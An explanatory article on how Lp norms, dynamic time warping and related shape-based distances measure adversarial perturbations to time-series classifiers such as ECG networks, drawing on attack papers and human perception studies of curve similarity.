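# Shape-based distance measures for adversarial examples on time series

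## Time series, adversarial examples and what "similar" can mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it, although a competent person would still read it correctly. The best-known examples are pictures, where researchers usually measure the alteration by comparing the old and new versions pixel by pixel. This approach works poorly for signals that people read as curves, such as heart recordings. A faint jitter along a smooth curve can be obvious immediately, while a curve shifted slightly to the right may look the same even though many of its values have changed. Shape-based distance measures are attempts to quantify the difference that people see. Some score how smooth the alteration is, some let one signal stretch in time before the comparison, and others measure the work needed to move one signal's mass until it matches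 the other.

### Signals and the networks that classify them

A time series is a list of numbers measured in order over time, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). The standard example here is the electrocardiogram (ECG). Electrodes on the skin pick up the heart's voltage, a device samples it many times a second, and a cardiologist reads the samples as a line. Each normal beat appears as a low bump (the P wave), a narrow spike (the QRS complex) and a broader bump (the T wave). The spike normally lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds in adults. At 300 samples a second, each spike takes up 24 to 30 of the 9,000 numbers in a thirty-second recording, so a small share of the data can carry a lot of medical meaning.

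Two early studies of altered ECGs, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) and *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020), used the same public dataset from a 2017 competition. It contains 8,528 recordings like those a smartwatch takes, each from a single lead (one electrical view of the heart). Of these, 5,076 show a normal rhythm, 758 show atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), 2,415 show some other rhythm, and 279 are mostly noise.

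A classifier takes such a list of numbers and returns one of the classes. Both studies used convolutional networks, which slide short filters along the signal to pick up local patterns and combine these layer by layer into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, and the network returns the class with the highest probability. Convolutional networks are no longer the newest kind, and Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, describe transformers, which learn first from large stores of unlabelled ECGs, as the dominant design. The definitions below require only a function from signals to classes, so they apply to transformers too.

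### What counts as an adversarial example

Let x be the original signal and x_adv the altered one. Their difference, δ = x_adv − x, is the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) calls x_adv an adversarial example when the network gives the two signals different classes and the size of δ is at most some small number ε. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) uses the same definition but allows any distance measure between x and x_adv.

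Neither version mentions the correct label. The everyday idea depends on it, though, because a network that changes its answer has made no mistake if the alteration has really turned a normal rhythm into an abnormal one. Both versions leave the label out because only a person can check it, and an attack algorithm may try hundreds of candidate signals for each recording. They use the bound ε instead. As Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, this assumes that no change smaller than ε alters the correct label.

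Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and wants. A white-box attacker has full access to the network, including its design and parameters, whereas a black-box attacker can at most submit signals and see the outputs. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong class, but a targeted attack must produce a particular class chosen beforehand. The choice of target matters for ECGs because classifying atrial fibrillation as normal can leave a patient untreated, while classifying a normal rhythm as atrial fibrillation can support a bill for unnecessary treatment.

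White-box access gives an attacker the network's gradients, which show whether raising or lowering each number in the signal pushes the network towards a wrong answer. The fast gradient sign method changes every number by ε in whichever direction is harmful, in a single step. Iterative methods, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), take many smaller steps and bring the signal back inside the permitted region after each one. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tried a one-step and an iterative attack on 85 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of labelled series, and reduced a network's accuracy by an average of 43.2% and 56.89% respectively. One dataset contains spectra of coffee beans, which are ordered by wavelength rather than time, though the network treats them the same way. A small perturbation made it classify Robusta beans as the more expensive Arabica.

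### Two ways to pose the attack, and what the distance decides

Write C(x) for the class the network gives to x, and d for whatever distance the attacker has chosen. One way to pose the problem fixes a budget:

find x_adv such that d(x, x_adv) ≤ ε and C(x_adv) ≠ C(x).

For a targeted attack the last condition becomes C(x_adv) = t, where t is the target class. The other way fixes the outcome and asks for the smallest change that achieves it:

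minimise d(x, x_adv) subject to C(x_adv) = t.

Gradient methods handle that condition poorly, since a class either flips or does not. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual way round, which is to replace the condition with a penalty. In the form that Chen and colleagues apply to ECGs, the attacker minimises

d(x, x_adv) + c · f(x_adv),

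where f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, or zero if that difference is negative. Suppose the target is "normal", its logit is 2, and atrial fibrillation leads with 5. Then f is 3, and it shrinks to zero as "normal" draws level. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If c is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the signal almost alone and fail. If it is too large, the attack pays for more distortion than it needs, so attackers search over several values. Attacks on images carry one more condition, that pixel values stay within their fixed range. Chen and colleagues drop it for ECGs.

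The distance appears in both versions, and it governs the defence as well. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single expression:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label, L for the loss (a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse), and S for the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all those of size ε or less. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is training. If the loss stays small for every δ in S, no allowed attack fools the network. This guarantee covers only perturbations in S. A perturbation outside S may look harmless to a cardiologist and still fool the network. A certificate, which guarantees that no change within a stated distance alters the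 model's decision, has the same limit. The choice of d therefore determines which attacks count and what the defender trains and certifies against.

A badly chosen distance can leave gaps, but it can also do more harm by making a network's mistakes count as robustness. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network for handwritten digits that was certified on 87% of the test images, meaning that changing each pixel by up to 0.4 could not alter its correct answer on them. They then made changes within that limit that aimed to turn one digit into another for human readers. The network's answer matched people's on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those the researchers altered by hand. Its certified robustness included a failure to respond to changes that should have altered its answer.

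Some recent work still bounds the perturbation δ by its Lp norm, a measure of size computed from the absolute values of its entries. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) train a second network to produce perturbations for time series in a single pass, without using gradients during the attack. They define the permitted perturbations by an Lp bound, but acknowledge that sequential data bring constraints of smoothness and physical plausibility.

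### Three meanings of similarity

Someone who asks for a distance that "captures similarity" may want one of several guarantees. *Closeness to the original* means that the original and altered signals look alike when shown together. *Natural appearance* means that the altered signal, seen alone, looks like an unaltered recording. *Label preservation* means that a competent person would still assign the altered signal to the original's class.

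Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make similar distinctions among attackers in general. Some attackers need a change that nobody can detect, some only need to preserve the content, and some only need an input that arouses no suspicion. For example, a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture crudely to evade detection software, because the audience just wants to see the fight.

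An ECG can be similar to another in one of the three senses but not in the others. Suppose an attacker replaces a patient's recording with a clean one from somebody else. The substitute looks natural, since it is a recording of a real heart, but it is not close to the original, because the beats fall at other moments and the waves have other proportions. If the patient has atrial fibrillation, the substitute preserves the label only if the donor has it too. If the donor has a normal rhythm, a network that outputs "normal" is classifying the substitute correctly.

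Chen and colleagues call this a substitution attack when the donor comes from the class the attacker wants, and they distinguish it from adversarial examples. They add that a system with the patient's earlier recordings on file could catch it, because an ECG can identify the person it came from. That seems reasonable. *Exploring the feasibility of real-time on-device ECG biometric classification*, a 2026 comparison of ECG identification systems, lists a network that identified people in a set of about 100,000 patients, with a score of 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

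Standard attacks tend instead to preserve the label but make the recording look unnatural. Han and colleagues found that PGD leaves square-edged steps on an ECG that no heart would produce. Chen and colleagues saw rows of tiny peaks, almost impossible in a cardiac rhythm, on a recording altered under a pointwise distance, yet the cardiologists they consulted assigned recordings altered this way to the same class as the originals. A change could also stay close to the original recording but lose the label. For example, P waves are low, so flattening them alters the trace only slightly, but their absence is one of the signs by which cardiologists recognise atrial fibrillation.

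Which guarantee matters depends on who looks at the signal and what else they can see. In one *ECGadv* scenario, a cardiologist alters recordings to deceive an insurer's checking software. Because the insurer never sees the originals, it matters a great deal that the altered recordings look natural, but their closeness to the originals hardly matters unless the insurer also has older recordings of the same patient.

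Label preservation is the hardest of the three to build into a distance. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if every signal is nearer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone who had one could classify every new signal correctly by comparing it with one labelled example from each class and choosing the class of the nearest. A simple formula that guaranteed the label would therefore make the neural network unnecessary, so any practical distance can only approximate the guarantee, and people have to check how well it does so.

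### z-normalisation

Many programs rescale a series before they compare or classify it. z-normalisation subtracts the mean μ of the series from every value and divides by the standard deviation σ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / σ.

The result has mean 0 and variance 1. Adding a constant k to the whole series also shifts the mean by k, so xᵢ − μ and σ do not change and the offset disappears. Multiplying the series by a positive constant scales xᵢ − μ and σ equally, so the constant cancels.

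Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, justify z-normalisation with a dataset that tracks the height of an actor's hand, with or without a gun. If the camera zooms in at the next session, or an actor wears higher heels, the raw numbers change even though the gesture is the same. An attack that only adds a constant to a signal has no effect on a network that z-normalises its input, because the network receives the same numbers as before. Chen and colleagues keep their altered ECGs at mean 0 and variance 1 so that normalisation cannot easily remove the perturbation.

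Z-normalisation discards amplitude, which sometimes carries meaning. In a nearly flat signal, σ is tiny, so dividing by it amplifies faint noise into large swings, as *Evaluation of k-means time series clustering based on z-normalization and NP-Free* (2024) notes. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) reports that normalisation in the benchmark archive is inconsistent, and that one heart dataset, ECG200, contains such a bad error that the sum of the squared values alone separates the classes perfectly.

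An offset is harmless only if it covers the whole recording. Raising just the stretch between the spike and the T wave looks like a sign of a heart attack, and z-normalisation does not remove the change.

### When a "metric" is not a metric

In this literature "metric" often means any score of difference. Mathematicians ask for more. A function d is a metric if, for all signals x, y and w,

- d(x, y) is never negative, and is zero only when x = y;
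- d(x, y) = d(y, x);
- d(x, w) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, w), the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

Several of the "metrics" that follow fail this test. The smoothness metric is zero for two signals that differ only by a constant, and dynamic time warping can violate the triangle inequality. Squaring an ordinary distance can violate it too. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Chen and colleagues use a squared distance like this as their baseline.

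A measure that is not a metric can still be useful. A cardiologist, for example, may well want an offset to count as no change. But some convenient arguments no longer work. Suppose a certificate covers everything within distance 5 of x, and y lies at distance 2 from x. If the measure satisfies the triangle inequality, the certificate also covers everything within distance 3 of y. Otherwise, that conclusion doesn't follow.

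### The pulse example

The measures can give conflicting results even on a signal of six points. In this example, the original signal is flat except for a single pulse, and it has three altered versions.

| Signal | Values | Perturbation δ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | none |
| Offset: add 0.1 everywhere | (0.1, 0.1, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Zigzag: add 0.1 and −0.1 in turn | (0.1, −0.1, 1.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) |
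| Shift: move the pulse one step later | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0) |

Z-normalisation turns the original into roughly (−0.45, −0.45, 2.24, −0.45, −0.45, −0.45) and the offset version into exactly the same list. The zigzag remains, giving (−0.16, −0.62, 2.19, −0.62, −0.16, −0.62). The shift also remains, because the mean and variance don't depend on the order of the values. The shifted version therefore has the same normalised values as the original, but with the peak in fourth place instead of third.

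The changes a good distance should ignore depend on the concept the classifier has to recognise, as Belkhouja and colleagues observe, so no formula can determine them. The shift is irrelevant if the question is whether a beat occurred at all, but if the question is whether the beats come at regular intervals, a late beat may be what the cardiologist is looking for.

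## What Lp norms measure and what they miss

An Lp norm reduces the perturbation δ to a single number. It takes the absolute value of each entry, raises it to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root of the total:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Work on adversarial examples mostly uses three versions:

- L1 is the sum of the absolute values.
- L2 is the square root of the summed squares. It equals the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between x and x_adv, if each signal is a point in a space with n dimensions.
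- L∞ is the largest absolute value, which the formula approaches as p grows.

The choice of p determines how an attacker can distribute changes across a time series. An L∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change any number of readings by up to 0.1 each. Under an L2 budget, changing more readings leaves less room to change each one. On an ECG with 9,000 readings, changing every reading by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 0.1 × √9,000, or about 9.5, the same as changing a single reading by 9.5. For a series of n readings, the L2 norm of a change is at least its L∞ norm and at most √n times that norm.

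### Order and sign drop out

For the pulse example the norms come out as follows.

| Altered version | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.6 | 0.245 | 0.1 |
| Zigzag | 0.6 | 0.245 | 0.1 |
| Shift | 2 | 1.414 | 1 |

The offset and the zigzag both have an L2 norm of √(6 × 0.1²) = √0.06 ≈ 0.245. Their perturbations differ only in sign, and taking absolute values removes the signs. The norms also don't depend on order in time, because a sum or a maximum is the same in any order. Rearranging the zigzag's perturbation as (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) turns it into a single step down but leaves all three norms unchanged. Six entries of size 0.1 can have 64 combinations of signs, and every Lp norm gives them all the same value.

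The norms also do not depend on the original signal. Adding a bump of height 0.1 gives the same norm on top of a tall spike as on a flat stretch, although on an ECG a low bump just before the spike could be mistaken for a P wave.

Some attacks produce perturbations that differ only in ways Lp norms don't measure. When Baronov and colleagues apply their single-pass attack, they keep only the sign of each number that the attacking network outputs and multiply it by ε. Every perturbation made this way at a given ε has the same L1, L2 and L∞ norms, regardless of which readings go up and which go down.

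### Too permissive and too strict

Papers that criticise Lp norms often say that the norms fail to capture "true similarity" between time series. One complaint is that Lp is too permissive, because a small budget can allow changes it should exclude, such as a visible sawtooth or a change of the correct class. The other is that Lp is too strict, because it can assign a large distance to a change that doesn't matter, such as a slight delay. Belkhouja and colleagues make both complaints on the same page of their paper on dynamic time warping, without separating them.

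They need separating because they require opposite changes to the budget. Lowering ε excludes more sawtooth but also more harmless delays, while raising it admits more of both. The pulse example shows that no compromise value exists. An L2 budget must be at least 1.414 to admit the one-step shift, but deleting the pulse altogether, which leaves a flat line, has an L2 norm of only 1. Any L2 budget that admits the shift therefore also admits the deletion, as well as a zigzag of amplitude 0.57, more than half the height of the pulse. Under L∞, the shift and the deletion both have a norm of 1, and a budget that large permits a zigzag as tall as the pulse.

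### The argument from how people read lines

The complaint that Lp permits visible damage got its fullest statement from Chen and colleagues, whose argument has three premises.

1. People see lines differently from shades. Each number in an image sets the brightness or colour of a pixel, while each number in an ECG sets the height of a line, and human eyes are not equally sensitive to the two.
2. When people compare lines, they attend mainly to the overall pattern. Chen and colleagues rest this on two earlier studies in which people ranked curves by similarity.
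3. Lp norms add up the change at each point, so they do not fully describe the pattern.

They conclude that a norm that works tolerably for images is unsuitable for ECGs, and that an attacker who minimises it will produce suspicious recordings.

To support the first premise, they take an array of numbers between −1 and 1 and make a second array by adding a few perturbations of amplitude 0.1. They draw both arrays once as lines and once as strips of grey. The difference is easier to see in the lines. They ask readers to judge this by eye and did not test it on anyone. The strength of the effect must also depend on the height of the plot. A change of 0.1 is 5% of the range, so it moves the line five millimetres on a plot ten centimetres tall but only half a millimetre on a plot one centimetre tall.

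Even if accepted, the demonstration is not enough to support the conclusion, because it keeps the perturbation fixed and changes the display. If the same perturbation is easier to see in a line than in a strip of grey, one could keep the norm and give lines a smaller perturbation budget. An argument against the norm itself has to keep the display fixed and compare two perturbations of equal norm, one conspicuous and the other not. The offset and the zigzag are such a pair, and their arithmetic establishes the third premise. The rows of tiny peaks that Chen and colleagues found on an ECG attacked under L2 also support this premise, although they come from a single recording.

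The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is an empirical claim about people. Ranking curves that plainly differ is also a somewhat different task from spotting a faint alteration to one curve, which is what an attacker worries about.

### Does a small budget reach another class?

A visible sawtooth may not change the diagnosis, but a more serious criticism of Lp attacks is that they turn a signal into a real member of another class. The best-known evidence comes from WISDM, a public set of phone accelerometer recordings of people doing six everyday activities. Belkhouja and colleagues report that some WISDM series from different classes lie within an L2 distance of 2 of each other, while two standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method and PGD, need an ε of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the series. The altered signal can therefore be farther from its original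 than the original is from a recording of another activity.

The comparison works only if both figures use the same norm, and it is unclear whether they do. Belkhouja and colleagues name L2 as the norm for the distance between classes but give no norm for ε. They built these attacks with CleverHans, an open-source library whose documentation page, *attacks module*, lists L∞ as the default for both attacks. If they kept that default, ε = 2 limits the change to each reading, not the L2 norm of the whole perturbation. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) lists WISDM inputs as 200 time steps on three channels, or 600 values. With L∞, the fast gradient sign method changes every value by ε, so at ε = 2 its perturbation would have an L2 norm of 2 × √600, or about 49.

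The main point holds despite the mismatch. The L∞ norm never exceeds the L2 norm, so two series within an L2 distance of 2 are also within an L∞ distance of 2. Under either norm, a budget of 2 around certain WISDM recordings therefore includes a real recording of a different activity. This is more surprising if ε is an L2 budget, which is arguably small because it comes to about 0.08 per reading when spread evenly over all 600. An L∞ budget of 2 lets the attack change every reading by 2, and few people would have expected so large a budget to keep a series in its class. Belkhouja and colleagues ran both attacks with ε below 1 in their own experiments, partly because they feared that larger values would change the class. The WISDM figures therefore justify avoiding a budget of 2, but they don't show that the attacks in those experiments crossed into other classes.

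The figures also compare an extreme case with a typical one, since the distance between classes describes the closest pairs and the 70% describes most of the dataset. CySER's *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning* (2025), a set of workshop slides, gives the smallest distance for each of the fifteen pairs of WISDM classes. The values range from 0.003 to 0.015, but they cannot be compared with the figure of 2 because the slides do not define the normalisation used. A single mislabelled window can also make a minimum distance tiny. Some activities, such as sitting and standing, may be close under any distance because the phone barely moves during either.

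Even when the nearest recording of another activity is within reach, the attack may not move towards it. A perturbation of length 2 can point in a huge number of directions in a space of 600 dimensions, and the attack follows the direction that raises the network's loss.

Belkhouja and Doppa make similar comparisons that are clearer about the norm. In Chlorine Concentration, a dataset with 166 readings per series, some series from different classes are within an L2 distance of 0.3 of each other, and the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3 perturbs the series by about 0.3 on average. In a second activity dataset, HAPT, the Carlini and Wagner attack produced several perturbations with an L∞ norm of 1.5 or more, while many pairs of series from different classes were closer than that. They found much the same in most of their other datasets. They don't give exact counts for HAPT, but that comparison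 at least uses the same norm for the perturbations and the distances between classes.

Switching from L2 to another Lp norm does not seem to help. Belkhouja and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of two datasets under L1 and L∞, and the classes overlapped, as they had under L2. This is weak evidence on its own, because flattening many dimensions into two can make separate groups overlap.

If Lp attacks do change a series' true class, they also harm adversarial training, which labels each altered series with the class of its original and so trains the network on wrong labels. Belkhouja and Doppa found that training on Lp attacks lowered accuracy on unaltered series, and they took the drop as a sign of wrong labels. They may be right, but adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images too, even though small perturbations rarely change what an image shows.

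### When a harmless shift counts as large

Lp norms can also be too strict, which follows from their definition. They compare readings at the same time step, so a feature that moves counts twice, once where it disappeared and once where it reappeared. That is why the shifted pulse has an L2 norm of √2 while the deleted pulse has an L2 norm of 1. Once the feature has left its old position, moving it farther doesn't change the norm, so a pulse that arrives three steps late has the same norms as one that arrives one step late. On an ECG sampled 300 times a second, a delay of a tenth of a second is enough to move each spike clear of its old position.

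Small changes of speed can also produce large L2 distances. Belkhouja and colleagues mention the Doppler effect, which changes the frequency of a signal when its source moves. If a sine wave of height 1 that completes 50 cycles over 9,000 readings is sped up by 2%, it completes 51 cycles instead. The two waves drift apart until, halfway through, one peaks where the other dips, and the L2 distance between them is √9,000, or about 95. Replacing the original with a flat line, which erases the signal, gives a smaller distance of about 67.

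Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, use this criticism of Lp norms to motivate a defence for anomaly detectors, which flag unusual stretches in data such as network traffic or medical readings. In their example, shifting or rescaling a series slightly in time raises its Lp distance from 0.2 to 1.4, although they regard its meaning as unchanged. Dynamic time warping, which aligns the curves before comparing them, keeps the distance at 0.2. These numbers are illustrative and do not measure how often this happens in real data. The example also assumes that the change in timing is not itself the anomaly.

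A network might therefore misclassify every recording that starts a tenth of a second late and still do well in a robustness test with a small L2 budget.

### The case for keeping Lp

One reply to the critics is that a perturbation of any shape is hard to see if its L∞ bound is small enough. Cardiologists usually read ECGs at ten millimetres per millivolt, so a perturbation bounded by 0.01 millivolts moves the line by at most a tenth of a millimetre. That is less than the thickness of many printed lines, and no pattern of positive and negative changes will make it conspicuous. An L2 bound of the same size is at least as safe, since it also limits the largest change at any point.

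This is correct, and it answers the complaint about visible sawtooth if the budget is small, but not the complaint about shifts, since a smaller budget rules out even more of them. A small budget also preserves the label only if it is smaller than the gap between classes, which can be narrow. The close pairs in Chlorine Concentration are 0.3 apart over 166 readings, a root-mean-square difference of about 0.02 per reading. Whether a change is visible also depends on the scale, because a viewer can zoom in on a screen.

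A cap on amplitude can also have a physical meaning. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) studied a network used at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Bent crystals there steer stray particles out of the beam into an absorber. Operators rotate a crystal to find the right angle while two monitors record radiation, and the network classifies the resulting pair of series. Fink and colleagues model electronic noise as an independent random error on each reading, and derive an L∞ cap for each monitor from the standard deviation of its noise.

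The chosen multiple of the standard deviation strongly affects how often a whole series stays within the limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single reading stays within three standard deviations 99.7% of the time, but all 630 readings in a series do so only about 18% of the time. At four standard deviations, all 630 stay within the limit about 96% of the time.

In this setting it is right to ignore order. When errors are independent and come from the same distribution, every ordering of the same values is equally likely, so there is no reason to measure them differently. Such noise is jagged, and a distance that penalised jaggedness would exclude the disturbances the engineers expect. Fink and colleagues still find plain Lp budgets insufficient, because fluctuations in the beam reach both monitors at once. They keep the amplitude limit and add a second component that the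 two channels share, with a separate cap for each channel.

Lp norms are also convenient to work with. To bring a perturbation back inside an L∞ budget, PGD clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε. For L2, it multiplies the whole perturbation by one factor. Both operations take a single pass through the signal. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), who criticize Lp norms in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, acknowledge that the gradient of an Lp norm is easy to compute because the norm splits into separate terms. The distance they prefer sums over every possible alignment of two signals, so the time needed to compute it exactly grows with the square of their length.

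Belkhouja and Doppa face a similar problem when they limit changes in statistics such as the mean, standard deviation and skewness. They report that basic PGD cannot handle this constraint because no simple step brings a signal back within the limits. Scrambling the readings of an ECG would also leave all of these statistics unchanged.

Lp budgets were still in use in 2026, including the L∞ caps at CERN. Baronov and colleagues also tested their attack under an L∞ budget against recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks. Liu and colleagues object to Lp norms, but they still derive their certificate for dynamic time warping by proving an L2 guarantee and converting it.

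## How people judge whether two curves are alike

Chen and colleagues claim that people compare curves mainly by overall pattern. They base this claim on two studies in which people judged unaltered curves. Both studies came from work on search tools that list the stretches of data most similar to a pattern the user picks.

### Ranking matches to a sketch

In *Evaluating Subjective Accuracy in Time Series Pattern-Matching Using Human-Annotated Rankings*, Eichmann and Zgraggen (2015) began with a prototype that takes a curve drawn with a pen and returns a ranked list of matches. Some of the lists looked plainly wrong to them, so they collected human rankings for comparison. Six graduate students with no experience in time series analysis drew 112 patterns to search for in four datasets: crime reports in Chicago, Microsoft's share price, Michael Jordan's points per game and daily temperatures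 in eight American cities. Eichmann and Zgraggen kept eight of the drawings, two per dataset.

Crowd workers then ranked possible matches in two rounds. For each drawing, the researchers took every stretch of the right length from the dataset, sorted the stretches into 25 clusters and picked four at random from each. Five workers rated each of these 100 curves from 1 to 10 for its resemblance to the drawing, and the 15 with the highest median ratings went on to the second round. For each of the 105 possible pairs of these curves, nine workers chose the one that looked more like the drawing. A curve's final score was the sum of the shares of workers who preferred it in each of its 14 pairs.

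Three distance measures ranked the same 15 curves after z-normalisation. One was Euclidean distance (L2). Another was dynamic time warping (DTW), which may stretch or compress time to find the cheapest match. The last was SpADe, which looks for short stretches that match in both curves and chains them together. Spearman's rank correlation gave the agreement with the human ranking:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

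where n is the number of curves and dᵢ is the gap between curve i's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

DTW came closest to the human rankings. Euclidean distance did worse on some drawings and equally well on others. SpADe was competitive on year-long patterns but gave no meaningful distances for three short patterns of 7, 10 and 31 points. On one of the year-long patterns, ρ was 0.9 for DTW, 0.8 for SpADe and 0.775 for Euclidean distance. These values mean that a typical curve was about 1.9 places from its human rank under DTW and 2.9 places under Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance therefore followed people's judgement fairly well on this pattern, and with only 15 curves, the one-place difference between it and DTW could easily be due to chance.

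Some of DTW's advantage also came from partly correcting a distortion that ECG comparisons don't have. Pen strokes must be converted into evenly spaced readings before any measure can compare them, and two of the conversion methods badly distorted short drawings. Euclidean distance did very badly on some of these, while DTW partly compensated by stretching the curve back.

Eichmann and Zgraggen call their evidence "anecdotal" and ask for a proper statistical analysis. Workers had to pass a qualification test, but nobody filtered out careless answers, and the researchers would have swapped some of the pairs. The comparison also can't show whether people ignore differences in offset and amplitude, because z-normalisation had already removed them.

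### Brain recordings on three kinds of chart

In *Comparing Similarity Perception in Time Series Visualizations*, Gogolou, Tsandilas and colleagues (2018) replaced the sketches with a patient's electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. Neuroscientists had marked 205 possible epileptiform discharges in these recordings. Such a discharge is a spike of 20 to 70 milliseconds, usually followed by a wave of 70 to 200 milliseconds, so it looks a little like part of a heartbeat.

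Each trial showed a 401-millisecond stretch around one of these marks, together with four candidates from elsewhere in the data. Participants chose the candidate most similar to the query, without being told what "similar" meant. Two distance measures each supplied their best match and a weaker one ranked between 20th and 30th. The measures were DTW and Euclidean distance in the first experiment, and Euclidean distance with and without z-normalisation in the second. Gogolou and colleagues used only queries on which the two measures clearly disagreed, meaning that none of one measure's top five matches appeared in the other's top ten.

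Eighteen people, mostly students and researchers from various sciences, took part in each experiment, and each judged 20 queries on three kinds of chart: ordinary line charts, colour fields and horizon graphs. A colour field replaces the line with a strip whose colour, from red to blue, shows the value at each moment. A horizon graph cuts the vertical range into bands, colours them and overlays them, so that colour and height together show the value. The participants always saw the original values, even when a measure had normalised or warped them to find the match.

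| Chart | Best DTW match chosen, per choice of best Euclidean match | Best normalised match chosen, per choice of best unnormalised match |
|---|---|---|
| Line chart | 1.87 | 1.33 |
| Horizon graph | 2.64 | 0.56 |
| Colour field | 1.23 | 1.55 |

People tended to prefer the DTW match on every type of chart, most strongly on horizon graphs and least on colour fields. Chart type mattered even more in the second experiment. On horizon graphs, people preferred matches with the same height and offset as the query, probably because a slight vertical change can move part of a curve into a band of another colour. On line charts and colour fields they leaned the other way, but their choices varied so much that this may be due to chance. For line charts, which cardiologists use, there is therefore much better evidence that people tolerate differences in timing than that they ignore differences in height.

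This experiment also bears on Chen and colleagues' untested claim that people see lines differently from shades. The colour fields and line charts displayed identical numbers, but people's choices differed, at least on timing. A follow-up, *Comparing Time Series Similarity Perception under Different Color Interpolations* (Gogolou, Tsandilas and colleagues, 2018), tested whether a more even colour scale would change the results for colour fields, and found no statistically significant difference. But all of these experiments recorded which curve looked most similar, and did not measure how large a change has to be before people see it, which was the subject of Chen and colleagues' pictures.

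Gogolou and colleagues probably helped DTW by shifting the curves sideways on the screen so that nobody could compare them point by point. They did this partly to avoid putting DTW at a disadvantage. This setup suits a neuroscientist looking for the same pattern at different moments, but an insurer who lays a submitted ECG over an older copy of the same recording would see a shift immediately.

### Disagreement and expertise

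The participants often disagreed. On line charts, their agreement was 0.44 in the first experiment and 0.33 in the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. This means that two people choosing among four candidates picked the same one about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 50% in the second. Participants picked the weaker matches about half as often as the best matches in the first experiment and a third as often in the second. Because viewers differ this much, no single formula can predict every viewer's choice.

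Both ranking studies relied on lay judgement, and experts may use other criteria. The neuroscientists who supplied the EEGs told Gogolou and colleagues that a discharge can be stretched or compressed and still count as one, but they could not say how much its height matters. They judge a spike against the background activity around it and sometimes need to see other sensors. Even so, experts often disagree about these discharges. A cardiologist reading an ECG will look for the P wave, which a lay viewer has no reason to consider important.

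*Ranking Time Series using a Time Warping Ideal Point Model* (2026) attributes disagreement among experts who label medical series one at a time to inconsistent thresholds. It proposes asking them to compare two series instead, which is easier and gives more consistent answers. Its ideal point model assumes that experts have an ideal series in mind and tend to prefer whichever of the two is closer to it. The model measures closeness with DTW or with time warp edit distance, which *Time Warp Edit Distance with Stiffness Adjustment for Time Series Matching* (2007) defines as the smallest total penalty for edits that turn one series into the other. The model produced accurate rankings even when the annotations were noisy, so elastic distances like these are a reasonable way to model experts' comparisons, although the experts were ranking distinct series rather than judging whether two were alike.

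### What people keep when they redraw a line

Neither ranking study tested roughness, which is the most visible change a standard attack makes to an ECG. Studies of drawing come closer to testing it, because a person who copies a line has to decide what to leave out.

For *Expressive Time Series Querying with Hand-Drawn Scale-Free Sketches*, Mannino and Abouzied (2018) asked 150 crowd workers to draw eight marked stretches of real data, two of them from ECGs. The chart and the canvas were on separate pages, so the workers could not trace. Other workers rejected 270 of the 1,200 drawings as poor likenesses. The remaining drawings mostly kept the slopes, peaks and troughs, and only 11% were missing one, but people stretched the shapes unevenly and exaggerated the width or depth of peaks. Only 7% of the drawings had tiny bumps along the line, and some of those bumps may have come from an unsteady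 hand. In a separate test, 20 people set sliders to show how much smoothing they wanted in a chart of search results. For most patterns they wanted some smoothing, though well under half of the maximum.

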